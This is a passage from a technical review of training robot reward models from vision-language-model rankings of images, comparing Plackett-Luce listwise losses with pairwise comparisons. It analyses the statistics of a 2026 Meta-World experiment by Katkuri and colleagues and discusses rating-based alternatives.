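The average comparison doesn't get harder, though. Any two frames in a randomly drawn list are two random frames, so their expected gap is 1/3 at every ranking size, and about 10% of pairs are within 0.05. A longer list has more hard pairs and more easy pairs in the same proportion. Random guesses on the hard pairs still do little damage, but if the judge breaks ties by something irrelevant, a longer list repeats the same false preference more often.

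Frames from a real replay buffer are harder to rank than frames with uniformly distributed progress, because many of them show no progress. In Katkuri and colleagues' runs, 18 of the first 19 trajectories come from the unguided warm-up. The buffer can hold every frame of the run, so these 9,000 warm-up frames stay in it. Even a successful attempt begins with frames in which the arm is still approaching a closed drawer. If 80% of frames show no progress, nearly every list of five contains an exact tie, so the smallest gap is zero.

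But the same buffer is also a reason to use longer lists. The reward model learns nothing about opening drawers from a pair of frames without progress. A list of five has a 67% chance of including at least one frame in which the drawer has moved, compared with 36% for a pair. When such frames are rare, a longer list is more likely to include both one of them and a failure to compare it with.

### Theory in favour of longer lists

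Several earlier analyses did not show any benefit from longer lists. The error bound by Zhu and colleagues grows with the square of the list length K, and two other bounds grow with K³. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a bound that gets smaller as K grows. In each round of their setting, the algorithm receives a context, such as a question, and selects up to K of the available actions, such as answers, for a labeller to rank. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a policy, and the error is the difference in reward between the best policy and this one.

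For lists of K items, a reward with d unknown parameters and T rounds, the main term of the bound is d/√(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Moving from pairs to lists of five multiplies this term by 0.63, so the algorithm would need only 40% as many rounds for the same guarantee. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat d/(K√T) in the worst case. The two bounds differ by a factor of √K, so longer lists could help more than the guarantee shows.

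The bound has a second term, which starts out very large but shrinks faster as T grows. For the full likelihood, it is d²K⁴e^{6B}/T, where B is at least 1 and limits the size of the reward parameters. With a single parameter, B = 1 and lists of five, the main term becomes larger only after about 300 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rank-breaking removes the factor of K⁴ and lowers this to about 800,000 rounds. Both are far above the 728 rankings in one of Katkuri and colleagues' runs. Bounds like this are usually very loose, so they neither guarantee that longer lists help with less data nor show that they fail.

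The theorem also requires conditions that VLM-based robot learning doesn't meet. The labeller must follow Plackett-Luce, the reward must be linear in known features, and the contexts must come from a fixed distribution. The algorithm must also start each list with the pair that would reduce its uncertainty most, then add one action at a time as long as the average uncertainty per item doesn't fall, so it can stop before it reaches K. Katkuri and colleagues instead get rankings from a VLM, train a neural network that learns its own features, and randomly draw lists of fixed length from a buffer that changes with the policy.

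Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with five-dimensional features, 100 contexts and 100 actions. They tried maximum list lengths of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and performance improved with length under both the full likelihood and rank-breaking. The improvement appeared within 200 rounds, far sooner than one would expect from the bound. For a maximum length of five, the losses in reward after 200 rounds were as follows:

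| How the algorithm chose what to show | Full likelihood | Rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Its current best action and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Five random actions | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Up to five actions, chosen for uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Rank-breaking did better in practice, but judging by the table, the loss function itself had little to do with it. With random lists, the two methods differ by only 0.01. The relative difference is larger when the algorithm chooses its lists, and Lee and colleagues attribute it to how the algorithm makes that choice. It has to approximate an average over possible rankings under the full likelihood, but can calculate the answer exactly under rank-breaking. The full-likelihood version also updates its estimates once per stage of the ranking, while the rank-breaking version updates them once per pair. The result is therefore compatible with the full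 likelihood's small statistical advantage when both methods are fit to convergence on the same rankings.

Longer lists also helped on two datasets of questions with ranked answers, where the team tested only the rank-breaking version and took the true scores from a trained reward model. Those scores didn't have to be linear in the features, as the theory assumes, yet longer lists still helped. But the main worry with a VLM is that it becomes less reliable as the list grows, and none of these simulated labellers did.

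### Why picking a winner isn't enough

A series of papers by Aadirupa Saha and Aditya Gopalan distinguishes between how many items the judge sees and how many it ranks. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018), an algorithm tries to find a nearly best item among n by repeatedly showing the judge k of them, and it can use earlier answers to choose each set. If the judge reports only the winner of each set, the number of queries needed in the worst case is proportional to (n/ε²) ln(1/δ), where ε is how much worse than the best the chosen item may be and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formula doesn't contain k, so showing ten items at a time instead of two reduces this number by at most a constant factor.

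This happens because two effects of using larger sets cancel out. With sets of k items, the algorithm needs only about n/k sets to cover all n items. But when the items are nearly equal, each wins only about one time in k, so the algorithm must show each set about k times as often to compare any two of them. If the judge also orders the top m items, each query provides more comparisons, and the number of queries falls by a factor of m. Saha and Gopalan's *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusions when the goal is to rank all n items nearly correctly.

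The m-fold saving is in the number of queries. A full ranking of k items needs roughly 1/k as many queries, but each query shows k items, so the total number of items shown stays about the same. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a longer list increases the information per image by less than a factor of four.

The worst case assumes items that are hard to tell apart. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019), the number of queries depends on how far each item is from the best one. When one item is far better than all the others, larger sets need up to k times fewer queries even with winner-only feedback, because the best item wins nearly every time and rules out several others at once. This advantage disappears when all items are close. Ranking more items also helped in the paper's simulations, where doubling m roughly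 halved the number of queries.

These results suggest that the program could compromise by showing the VLM five images but asking only for the best two in order. When the scores are nearly equal, this answer gives as much information as 3.1 separate pairwise comparisons, or 57% of the information in the full ranking, and the VLM doesn't have to invent an order for the three worst images. When the buffer is full of images of closed drawers, that would remove many forced guesses. The program can still use the Plackett-Luce loss by leaving out the later stages. Less is known about partial rankings outside Plackett-Luce. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) analyses winner-only and full-ranking feedback for a broader family of noise distributions and leaves the cases in between as an open question.

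### Three or five options in robot learning

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) compared lists of three and five robot trajectories in a driving simulator and a simulated lunar lander. The reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the landing pad. An algorithm chose the trajectories for each of 25 questions to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. The user either picked the best trajectory or ranked all of them, and the team modelled the rankings with Plackett-Luce. They ran each condition eight times and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones.

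This comparison used simulated users, whose answers were based on a reward that the team had chosen. Ranking led to significantly better estimates than picking the best, for both three and five trajectories. Ranking three did as well as picking the best of five. This fits the calculation for nearly equal items, in which ranking three is worth 2.3 pairs and picking the best of five is worth 1.6. However, the algorithm here selected trajectories to be informative.

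The experiment shows that a ranking is more valuable than a single choice, but it is weak evidence on whether lists of five are better than lists of three, and Palan and colleagues draw no conclusion about that. In their separate study with a physical Fetch robot, the 15 participants only chose between two trajectories at a time. Some of them complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the algorithm to generate each question. When questions take that long to generate, getting more information from each one is useful even if the person needs longer to answer. A program that draws frames at random from a buffer doesn't have this delay.

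### How much accuracy a longer list can afford to lose

The case for longer lists depends on how accurately a VLM orders the same two images when the prompt contains others. If accuracy stays the same, a longer list gives more preference information per query and per image. Katkuri and colleagues expect that accuracy might fall because the model has to reason over more images at once, but they don't report label accuracy for each ranking size. A robot policy's final success can't be used to measure label accuracy instead, because it also depends on exploration and on how well the reward model generalises.

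We can estimate how large a drop would cancel the gain. Suppose extra images make the judge's perceived scores noisier without adding bias. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving all the score gaps, and it cuts the information in each ranking to a quarter. At equal noise, a ranking of five carries as much information as 5.4 pairs, so the noise could increase by a factor of √5.4, or about 2.3, before the ranking carried less information than one pair at the original noise level.

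If the judge orders two images correctly 73% of the time when it sees them alone, its accuracy on them in a list of five could fall to about 61% before one ranking became less informative than one pair query. To provide at least as much information per image as a pair query, the ranking would need an accuracy of about 66% on those two images. These figures are rough because they assume nearly equal scores, but they leave considerable room for random error.

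They make no such allowance for systematic error, such as a VLM judging every image by the gripper instead of the drawer because the prompt is crowded. A test of how accuracy changes with list length should therefore check which errors become more common, as well as count them. It would need to show the same pairs alone and in lists of every length.

### Choosing images that differ

Much of the difficulty comes from drawing frames at random. If the program could space K frames evenly from no progress to complete success, the smallest gap would be 1/(K−1), which is K + 1 times the average of 1/(K²−1) under random drawing. With five frames, the closest pair would differ by 25% of the task instead of about 4%, and would be almost as easy to rank as the average random pair.

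This raises the best ranking size, but only up to the number of stages the judge can tell apart. If a VLM can reliably distinguish two drawers only when they differ by at least a quarter of the full opening, the program can space at most five frames evenly without making comparisons unreliable. Early in training, when the robot has opened the drawer by a tenth at most, even two frames are too similar for that judge to rank reliably. It would make sense to start with short lists and lengthen them as the buffer fills with more varied behaviour.

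Frames can also be too different to teach the reward model much. The information a pair provides about the size of the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct order. A pair with a gap of 4 provides about one-eleventh as much as a pair with a gap of 1, because the judge's answer is almost certain in advance. Frames from opposite ends of the task are easy to label, but once the model has learned to score an open drawer above a closed one, another such pair adds very little. A longer list can include both extremes and the intermediate stages where the model still has something to learn.

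A physical robot has no direct measurement of progress, so the program would have to space observations using the reward model's estimates or image features. Lee and colleagues' rank-breaking rule differs slightly, favouring pairs whose predicted scores are close but whose features differ in ways that earlier rankings haven't covered. This avoids near-duplicates, whose features hardly differ, and pairs whose order the model already predicts with confidence. Katkuri and colleagues tried lists of frames from different stages of the task and found a large improvement in a small pilot.

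### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Whether long lists look better than short ones can depend entirely on how the budget is measured. Katkuri and colleagues fix the number of queries at four per iteration, or 728 per run. A run with lists of five then shows the VLM 3,640 images and yields 7,280 implied pairs, while a run with single pairs shows it 1,456 images and yields 728 pairs.

The next table shows how much information each ranking size would provide under three budgets, each set to match 728 rankings of five. It uses the figures for nearly equal scores and gives the results as equivalent numbers of separate pairs, assuming that the judge is equally reliable at every ranking size.

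| Budget | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 728 queries | 728 | 1,699 | 2,791 | 3,955 |
| 3,640 images | 1,820 | 2,831 | 3,488 | 3,955 |
| 7,280 implied pairs | 7,280 | 5,662 | 4,651 | 3,955 |

With the same number of queries, lists of five provide more than five times as much information as pairs. With the same number of images, they provide about twice as much. But 7,280 separate comparisons provide more information than the same number of pairs implied by overlapping lists. Matching the number of implied pairs is useful for studying how dependence between pairs affects learning, but it makes little practical sense because the pairwise run would require ten times as many requests.

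Most teams pay for tokens, the units of text and image data that a VLM processes. Each request includes the instructions once and K images, so fixing the token budget is a compromise between fixing the number of queries and fixing the number of images. Longer instructions make long lists more favourable, because ranking more images per request means repeating the instructions less often. If the VLM also writes out a comparison before it answers, its output may grow with the number of pairs it discusses, which could cancel the saving from repeating the instructions less.

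For a physical robot, the scarcest resource may be the robot's time, which doesn't depend on K. A team limited by robot time could collect more rankings per iteration as well as longer ones, so it should compare values of K using the number of queries that works best for each. It should also choose K on one set of training runs and test it on another. Trying three values of K and reporting the best gives the listwise method three chances to do well by luck, while the pairwise method has only one.

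## The direct test on simulated manipulation tasks

In August 2026, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs released a preprint on what they believe is the first system to fit a Plackett-Luce reward to a VLM's rankings and train robot policies on that reward. They conclude that it trains policies "as effectively as" methods based on pairwise comparisons. Their results are compatible with that conclusion, but with only five training runs per method, they don't rule out large differences in either direction.

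### Tasks, methods and training runs

The robot is a simulated Sawyer arm from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks. The team chose three tasks in which it is easy to see whether the robot has finished. In Drawer Open, the arm hooks a handle and pulls. In Door Close, it pushes an open door shut. In Button Press, it moves horizontally to push a button into a box.

GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge throughout. The team compared four ways of using it:

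- **Plackett-Luce:** the judge ranks three, four or five images in one request, and the reward model trains on the full ranking likelihood.
- **Rank-breaking:** the judge gets the same kind of request, but the reward model trains on the implied pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
- **Single-query pairs:** the judge picks the better of two images in one request.
- **RL-VLM-F:** the judge compares two images with the two-stage prompt, which also allows it to answer "unsure".

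Each run lasted 100,000 time steps, or 200 attempts, and the first 18 attempts were warm-up. After each of the remaining 182, the program collected four judgments (M = 4) on images drawn uniformly at random, for a total of 728 judgments per run. RL-VLM-F needs two requests for each judgment, so it made 1,456 requests per run.

Eight versions learn from the judge, including three ranking sizes for each of the two listwise methods. The team trained every version five times on every task, using the same five random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, such as the network's starting weights. At the end of training, each policy made 20 attempts, and the team used Meta-World's own criterion to determine which succeeded.

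The table gives the average success rate and its standard error in percent. "Oracle" is a reference method that the team doesn't define.

| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, K = 3 | 74 ± 10.7 | 40 ± 16.4 | 22 ± 5.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 4 | 86 ± 3.7 | 48 ± 19.3 | 41 ± 18.4 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 5 | 81 ± 10.2 | 54 ± 13.2 | 26 ± 6.2 |
| Rank-breaking, K = 3 | 83 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 18.7 | 36 ± 13.2 |
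| Rank-breaking, K = 4 | 84 ± 9.1 | 52 ± 16.0 | 45 ± 8.2 |
| Rank-breaking, K = 5 | 89 ± 7.1 | 47 ± 22.0 | 7 ± 4.4 |
| Single-query pairs | 89 ± 5.1 | 39 ± 20.5 | 38 ± 15.9 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 4.9 | 39 ± 16.2 | 28 ± 12.3 |
| Oracle | 86 ± 10.4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 88 ± 8.0 |

Success depended much more on the task than on the method. Averaged over the eight versions that learned from the judge, the success rate was 85% on Drawer Open, 45% on Door Close and 30% on Button Press.

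Plackett-Luce did best with lists of four on Drawer Open and Button Press, but with lists of five on Door Close. Averaged over both losses and all three tasks, lists of three reached 50%, lists of four 59% and lists of five 51%, compared with 55% for single-query pairs. The lead of lists of four is little more than one standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

Katkuri and colleagues write that at least one Plackett-Luce ranking size matches or beats the other methods on every task. Going by the averages alone, this is true only on Door Close. On Drawer Open, the best Plackett-Luce version (86%) scored lower than rank-breaking with lists of five and the two pairwise methods. On Button Press, its best result was 41%, against 45% for rank-breaking. These gaps, and most of the gaps in Plackett-Luce's favour, are too small to show which method is better.

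### Plackett-Luce against rank-breaking

The comparison between Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking at the same ranking size is the cleanest in the experiment, because only the loss differs, while the prompt and the number of rankings stay the same. The team ran a paired t-test on each of the nine combinations of task and ranking size. The test takes the difference between the two methods' success rates for each of the five seeds, then compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

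In the table, a positive difference favours Plackett-Luce. We can calculate the 90% intervals from the success rates the team published for the individual runs.

| Task | K | Difference, in percentage points | p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3 | −9 | 0.436 | −31 to 13 |
| Drawer Open | 4 | 2 | 0.883 | −25 to 29 |
| Drawer Open | 5 | −8 | 0.607 | −39 to 23 |
| Door Close | 3 | −4 | 0.836 | −43 to 35 |
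| Door Close | 4 | −4 | 0.839 | −43 to 35 |
| Door Close | 5 | 7 | 0.830 | −58 to 72 |
| Button Press | 3 | −14 | 0.307 | −40 to 12 |
| Button Press | 4 | −4 | 0.845 | −45 to 37 |
| Button Press | 5 | 19 | 0.045 | 5 to 33 |

Only the last row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. In that row, Plackett-Luce averaged 26% and rank-breaking 7%, and Plackett-Luce was ahead on all five seeds. Katkuri and colleagues call this their clearest result and suggest that keeping the whole ranking can help when lists are long, but they advise caution.

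The caution is justified because, even if the two losses were equally good and the nine tests independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. To account for this, the team applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, giving 0.405.

Small samples have produced more convincing false positives than this one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated running task with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, though the algorithms performed equally well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran a single algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test between the groups gave p = 0.0016.

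Even if the Button Press difference is real, it comes from rank-breaking doing very badly, and Plackett-Luce's 26% was still below the 38% for single-query pairs. Rank-breaking may have done so badly because the pair loss is more sensitive than the full likelihood to the judge wrongly ranking a bad image first, especially in a long list. But rank-breaking with lists of five reached 89% on Drawer Open and 47% on Door Close, so this effect, if it exists, doesn't occur on every task.

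The nine comparisons together give stronger evidence than any single test, which has only five runs. Plackett-Luce averaged 52.4% across all nine, and rank-breaking averaged 54.1%. If we treat the runs as independent, the 90% interval for the average difference ranges from 11 points worse to 8 points better for Plackett-Luce. So a large overall advantage for either loss is unlikely, at least on these tasks with this judge.

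The theory predicts that the full likelihood needs 4% to 9% fewer rankings, but the experiment can't test this because the runs vary too much to show an effect that small.

### Equally good, or too few runs to tell?

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the two losses are equally good. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, it can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual threshold, the losses are judged equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin.

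Suppose we ignore differences in success of up to 10 percentage points. None of the nine intervals fits within that margin, or even within 25 points. The interval for the average over all nine comes close, fitting within 12 points. "As effectively" is therefore a reasonable guess about the average over these tasks, but the evidence for any particular task and ranking size is inconclusive.

This is because runs of the same method vary so much. On Door Close, for example, Plackett-Luce with lists of four succeeded in 50%, 10%, 100%, 80% and 0% of attempts on the five seeds. Measuring each success rate over 20 attempts adds a standard error of at most 11 percentage points, so most of the variation comes from training.

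If the paired differences between two methods have a standard deviation of 45 points, which is typical of the harder comparisons here, a paired t-test on five seeds is significant only if the average difference exceeds

2.776 × 45 / √5 ≈ 56 points

where 2.776 is the critical value for five pairs. Even a true difference of 56 points would often go undetected, since the observed average would fall below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 75 points.

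Matching the seeds made the test only slightly more sensitive. Matched seeds help when a seed that gives good results with one method also does so with the other, but the variance of the paired differences is only about 11% lower than it would be for unrelated runs. This is expected, because two runs that start from the same weights soon collect different images and get different answers. All these p-values are also approximate, because the t-test is meant for roughly bell-shaped results and these success rates cluster near zero and 100%.

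We can estimate how many runs would be enough. The standard formula for the number of seeds per method, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning experiments, recommends memorising, is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect with 80% probability. In the guide's example, σ is 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. The runs by Katkuri and colleagues vary far more than those in the example.

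| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Seeds per method to detect 20 points | Seeds per method to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 16 | 11 | 42 |
| Button Press | 26 | 27 | 106 |
| Door Close | 40 | 64 | 254 |

Most groups can't run 254 seeds for every method. It would probably take less compute to reduce the variation, for instance by averaging success over the last few checkpoints of a run, or to measure something less noisy than the final policy. For example, one could train a reward model with each loss on the same VLM rankings, then test how well each model orders new images whose true progress is available from the simulator. This test would require no policy training.

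### The best ranking size, picked afterwards

Most of the team's comparisons that favour Plackett-Luce over the pairwise methods use the ranking size that did best on that task. On Door Close, Plackett-Luce with lists of five reached 54% and both pairwise methods reached 39%. Katkuri and colleagues describe this as substantially outperforming RL-VLM-F, but they report no significance test for it. A paired t-test on the published runs gives a p-value of about 0.24.

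The 15-point lead is also about what selecting the best of three methods would produce by chance. If all three had the same true success rate on Door Close, the average of five runs for each would have a standard error of about 18 points, and the highest of the three averages would on average exceed the true rate by 0.85 standard errors, or 15 points. The same calculation gives about 10 points on Button Press, where Plackett-Luce's best version was 3 points ahead of single-query pairs and 13 points ahead of RL-VLM-F.

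With the ranking size fixed at four for all three tasks, Plackett-Luce averages 58% and single-query pairs average 55%. Plackett-Luce averages 45% with lists of three and 54% with lists of five. Someone choosing a ranking size before seeing any results would have no good reason to expect better policies from Plackett-Luce than from pairs.

### More comparisons without better policies

The team gave every method the same number of judgments so that each reward model would train on the same number of independently drawn groups. This favours the listwise methods. A run with lists of four yielded 4,368 implied pairs, while a run with single-query pairs yielded at most 728. If the judge is equally reliable at both lengths, a run with lists of five should contain over five times as much information as one with pairs.

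The success rates show no sign of this advantage. Drawer Open may be too easy to reveal it, since single-query pairs already reached 89% there. Pairs left plenty of room for improvement on Door Close (39%) and Button Press (38%), where lists of five reached 50% and 17%, averaged over the two losses. Noise could hide a modest benefit, but a benefit proportional to the extra information would probably have shown up on at least one of these two tasks.

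The judge may be less accurate when it ranks more images. Or its errors may be systematic, in which case more comparisons repeat them. Or 728 pairs may already be enough, and something else limits the policy, such as how well the robot explores. Katkuri and colleagues list "VLM label auditing" as enabled in their settings but don't report label accuracy, which would help to separate these explanations.

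A model's accuracy is not difficult to measure in a simulator. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports the accuracy of several models on 100 pairwise questions for each of ten tasks. On Drawer Open, Gemini-2.0-Flash was right 84% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 67% and GPT-4.1-nano 65%, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 questions, each figure could easily be off by several points, but Gemini's lead over the other two is clear.

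The test did not include GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, describes the model as designed for cost-sensitive work and roughly equivalent to the "nano" models of earlier GPT-5 families. It is much newer than GPT-4.1-nano and may be much more accurate, so we can't use the 65% figure to estimate its accuracy. But given that figure, we can't assume that a small model labels this task well.

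The choice of judge could matter more than the choice of loss or ranking size. If errors were random, moving from a judge with 65% accuracy to one with 84% would add very roughly as much information per question as moving from pairs to lists of five. Switching judges would also be affordable. OpenAI charges $0.20 per million input tokens for Luna, so at 10,000 tokens per request, the input for a run of 728 requests would cost about $1.50, or about $15 with the larger GPT-5.6 Terra.

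The experiment also has no version in which people rank the images, so we can't tell whether Plackett-Luce works less well on a VLM's rankings than on human ones. A program could produce some of the rankings needed for comparison. The simulator records how far open the drawer is, so the program could rank the images perfectly, then rank them again with Gumbel noise added to the scores. These noisy rankings would follow Plackett-Luce exactly. If policies trained on them did better than policies trained on equally accurate VLM rankings, the pattern of the VLM's errors, and not just their number, would explain the difference.

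### The gap to the Oracle

On Drawer Open, several methods did as well as the Oracle, whose success rate fell to 45% on one seed. On Door Close, the Oracle succeeded in every attempt on every seed, while no method that learned from the judge averaged more than 54%. On Button Press, the Oracle reached 88%, about twice the next-best method's rate.

How we interpret these gaps depends on what "Oracle" means, which varies between papers. In the original RL-VLM-F paper, Wang and colleagues use the term both for preference labels computed from the simulator's reward function and for policies trained directly on that reward. Chen and colleagues use it only for training directly on the simulator's reward.

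If the Oracle here learns from the same number of perfect preference labels, then 728 labels are enough to solve both tasks, and nearly the whole gap comes from the judge's mistakes. If it trains directly on the simulator's reward, the gap also includes the performance lost by learning a reward from a few hundred answers. Under either definition, 100,000 steps are enough to learn to close the door, so the short training run can't be the only explanation for the low success rates.

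Of the 40 Door Close runs that learned from the judge, nine ended with a success rate of at least 90% and twelve with 10% or less. All eight versions had at least one run of 90% or better, so the judge's labels can be good enough to teach this task under every method, but not in every run. Compounding labelling errors would explain this pattern, since only a policy that happens to move the door early fills the buffer with informative images.

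Button Press looks different because only one of its 40 runs reached 90%, which suggests a difficulty that most runs share. The images may be the cause. The button prompt's tie-breaking rule depends on the robot's fingertips, but the team made the robot transparent. If that includes the fingertips, the judge can't apply the rule, and all images from before the first contact tie exactly. Showing the judge only the fingertips and the button would be an easy test of this.

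### Fewer rankings, or better-chosen ones

In a smaller study on Drawer Open, the team used lists of three and cut the rankings per iteration from four to one, which reduced the requests per run from 728 to 182.

| Seed | Plackett-Luce, M = 1 | Rank-breaking, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 65% | 95% |
| 2 | 15% | 100% |
| 3 | 85% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 49% | 55% |

With four rankings per iteration, the same two methods had reached 74% and 83%. Single-query pairs reached 89% with 728 requests, 40 points more than Plackett-Luce reached with 182. A paired t-test on this difference gives p = 0.093, so it isn't significant. Katkuri and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't establish an advantage for the pairwise method, but the result mainly shows that the test is insensitive.

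They also point out that Plackett-Luce with one ranking per iteration matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five seeds, with an eighth of the requests. On the other three seeds it was behind by 35, 85 and 100 points. The low average fits the amount of information collected. If the judge is equally reliable for lists and pairs, 182 rankings of three are worth about 425 separate pairs, or about 2.3 each. That saves requests, but each ranking would have to be worth four pairs to match the 728 single-query pairs.

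Changing how the program chose images had a much larger effect. It built lists from different stages of the task, which the team calls state-diverse sampling, instead of drawing images uniformly. On Drawer Open, with one list of three images per iteration, the success rates on three seeds rose from 0%, 65% and 15% to 80%, 100% and 100%, raising the average from 27% to 93%.

This is the most promising result in the preprint, but it rests on only three seeds, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05. The baseline, uniform sampling, averaged 27% on these three seeds but 49% on all five, so the true gain may be closer to 45 points than to 66. Even so, 182 well-chosen lists did at least as well as 728 random ones, which averaged 85% on the same three seeds. One would expect this if random lists are full of near-identical images of a closed drawer.

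The team didn't try state-diverse sampling with pairs, so the result isn't evidence for Plackett-Luce over other methods. If training on pairs improved as much with this sampling, that would be a reason to change how the program selects images, whatever loss it uses.

State-diverse sampling did not solve Door Close. Increasing the number of state-diverse lists from one to five per iteration, or from 182 to 910 per run, raised average success from 25% to 62%. One seed rose from 65% to 75%, another rose from 0% to 100%, and the third stayed at 10%. Four uniformly drawn lists per iteration averaged 45% on the same seeds. The team didn't run uniform sampling with one or five lists on this task, so the separate effect of choosing diverse images is unknown.

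Katkuri and colleagues describe their main setting of four rankings per iteration as conservative because, they say, the original RL-VLM-F used 20 pairs per iteration. But Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that they queried 40 pairs every 4,000 steps on the drawer task. That is five per 500 steps, almost the same rate as in the new experiment. Their total budget was much larger because it covered far longer training. Training for longer would therefore bring the new experiment closer to the original than making more queries per iteration would.

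### The setup behind the successes

The team had to try several tasks and camera positions to find conditions where the method worked, because the VLMs they tested were sensitive to changes in the view and struggled with complicated scenes, especially ones that involve grasping. The three published tasks all involve moving a rigid object in a single, visible way. Results on them probably overstate how well a VLM can reward a robot on the other 47 tasks. The selection doesn't necessarily favour Plackett-Luce over pairwise comparisons, though, since all the methods depend on the same VLM judge.

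The transparent robot is another favourable condition. Wang and colleagues, who also made the robot transparent, suggest using image-editing software to remove the arm from real photographs. The team that tested Plackett-Luce hasn't tried it on a physical robot, soft objects or longer tasks.

They also tried Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and run. It produced no successful policy in preliminary tests, with 0% success on Reach, a Meta-World task in which the arm moves its gripper to a target point. They give no result for GPT-5.6 Luna on Reach, so the failure could come from the model, the task, or both. Whatever the cause, reproducing the published results currently requires paying for a commercial model, which OpenAI may eventually change or withdraw.

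Before the main experiment, the team tested an older version of the system on CartPole, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge and three lists of four images per iteration. Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking both reached 100%, so the code could learn an easy task with either loss, but this test can't show a difference between them.

Katkuri and colleagues say they will release their code in a public repository. This matters more than usual because AI models helped write the code and, by the team's account, materially affected the algorithms and experimental setup, although the team checked the reported data. Another group could use the code to add seeds to the existing comparisons, starting with Button Press and lists of five. If the 19-point advantage is real and the new runs vary as little as the first five pairs did, about ten new pairs would very probably confirm it.

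## Ratings, pairs and lists built from pairs as alternatives

In their Meta-World experiment, Katkuri and colleagues found no clear benefit from having a VLM judge rank several images at once, and the format of the question may be part of the reason. The judge could instead rate one image at a time, or compare two at a time so that a program can build a ranked list from the answers. Other options are to train the policy without a reward model, or to take comparisons from recorded data without using a judge.

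### Grading one image at a time

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes three arguments against pairs. Each answer conveys little information, so the reward model needs many of them. Each query contains two images or trajectories, which doubles the input. And when two attempts are about equally good, the VLM often labels one as better anyway. Allowing the VLM to answer "unsure" helps with these false preferences, but each pair discarded this way is a wasted query.

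The first two arguments don't count against joint rankings, because each query yields more information and each image is sent only once. The third applies even more strongly to them, because Katkuri and colleagues' prompt requires a complete order.

Luu and colleagues' ERL-VLM has Gemini-1.5-Pro analyse a single image in relation to the task and then use that analysis to grade it, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". In ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks, one image often shows too little, so ERL-VLM gives the model a sequence of images with the actions between them, and the model grades each step.

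To learn from the grades, the program rescales the reward model's scores in each training batch to run from 0 to 1. It divides that range into one band per grade. If R is an image's rescaled score and band i runs from b_i to b_{i+1}, then

P(grade i) ∝ exp(−(R − b_i)(R − b_{i+1}))

When a score falls inside a band, the two brackets have opposite signs, which makes that band's grade the most likely. With three equal bands, a score of 0 gives "bad" a probability of 0.43, "average" 0.35 and "good" 0.22. The program sets the boundaries so that each grade is as common under the model as in the judge's answers. If the judge answers "good" more often, the top band gets wider.

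Grades sort images into tiers. One grade places an image relative to every other graded image, while a pair label relates only two. Three equally common grades order two-thirds of all pairs of graded images. A three-level grade carries at most 1.6 bits per image, compared with 1.4 for a ranking of five images and 0.5 for a pair label without ties. But grades don't order the images within a tier, and they are comparable only if the judge applies the same standard in every request, which a ranking doesn't require.

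Early in training, nearly every image is rated "bad". The program cannot sensibly set the boundaries between grades from a batch with only one grade, and the reward model learns to predict the most common grade. Luu and colleagues therefore include every grade in each batch and give rare grades more weight in the loss. Rankings avoid this imbalance because every list has a first and a last place, but if all five images in a list show a closed drawer, the vision-language model has to guess the order.

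To handle noisy grades, Luu and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error. This helped more than any other change in their tests on three Meta-World tasks. Label smoothing, which assumes a fixed rate of random errors, did not help on the drawer task. The mean absolute error helped RL-VLM-F only slightly. Luu and colleagues suspect that ambiguous questions limit pairwise methods more than wrong labels do. If so, letting the judge declare ties may improve joint rankings more than a robust loss would.

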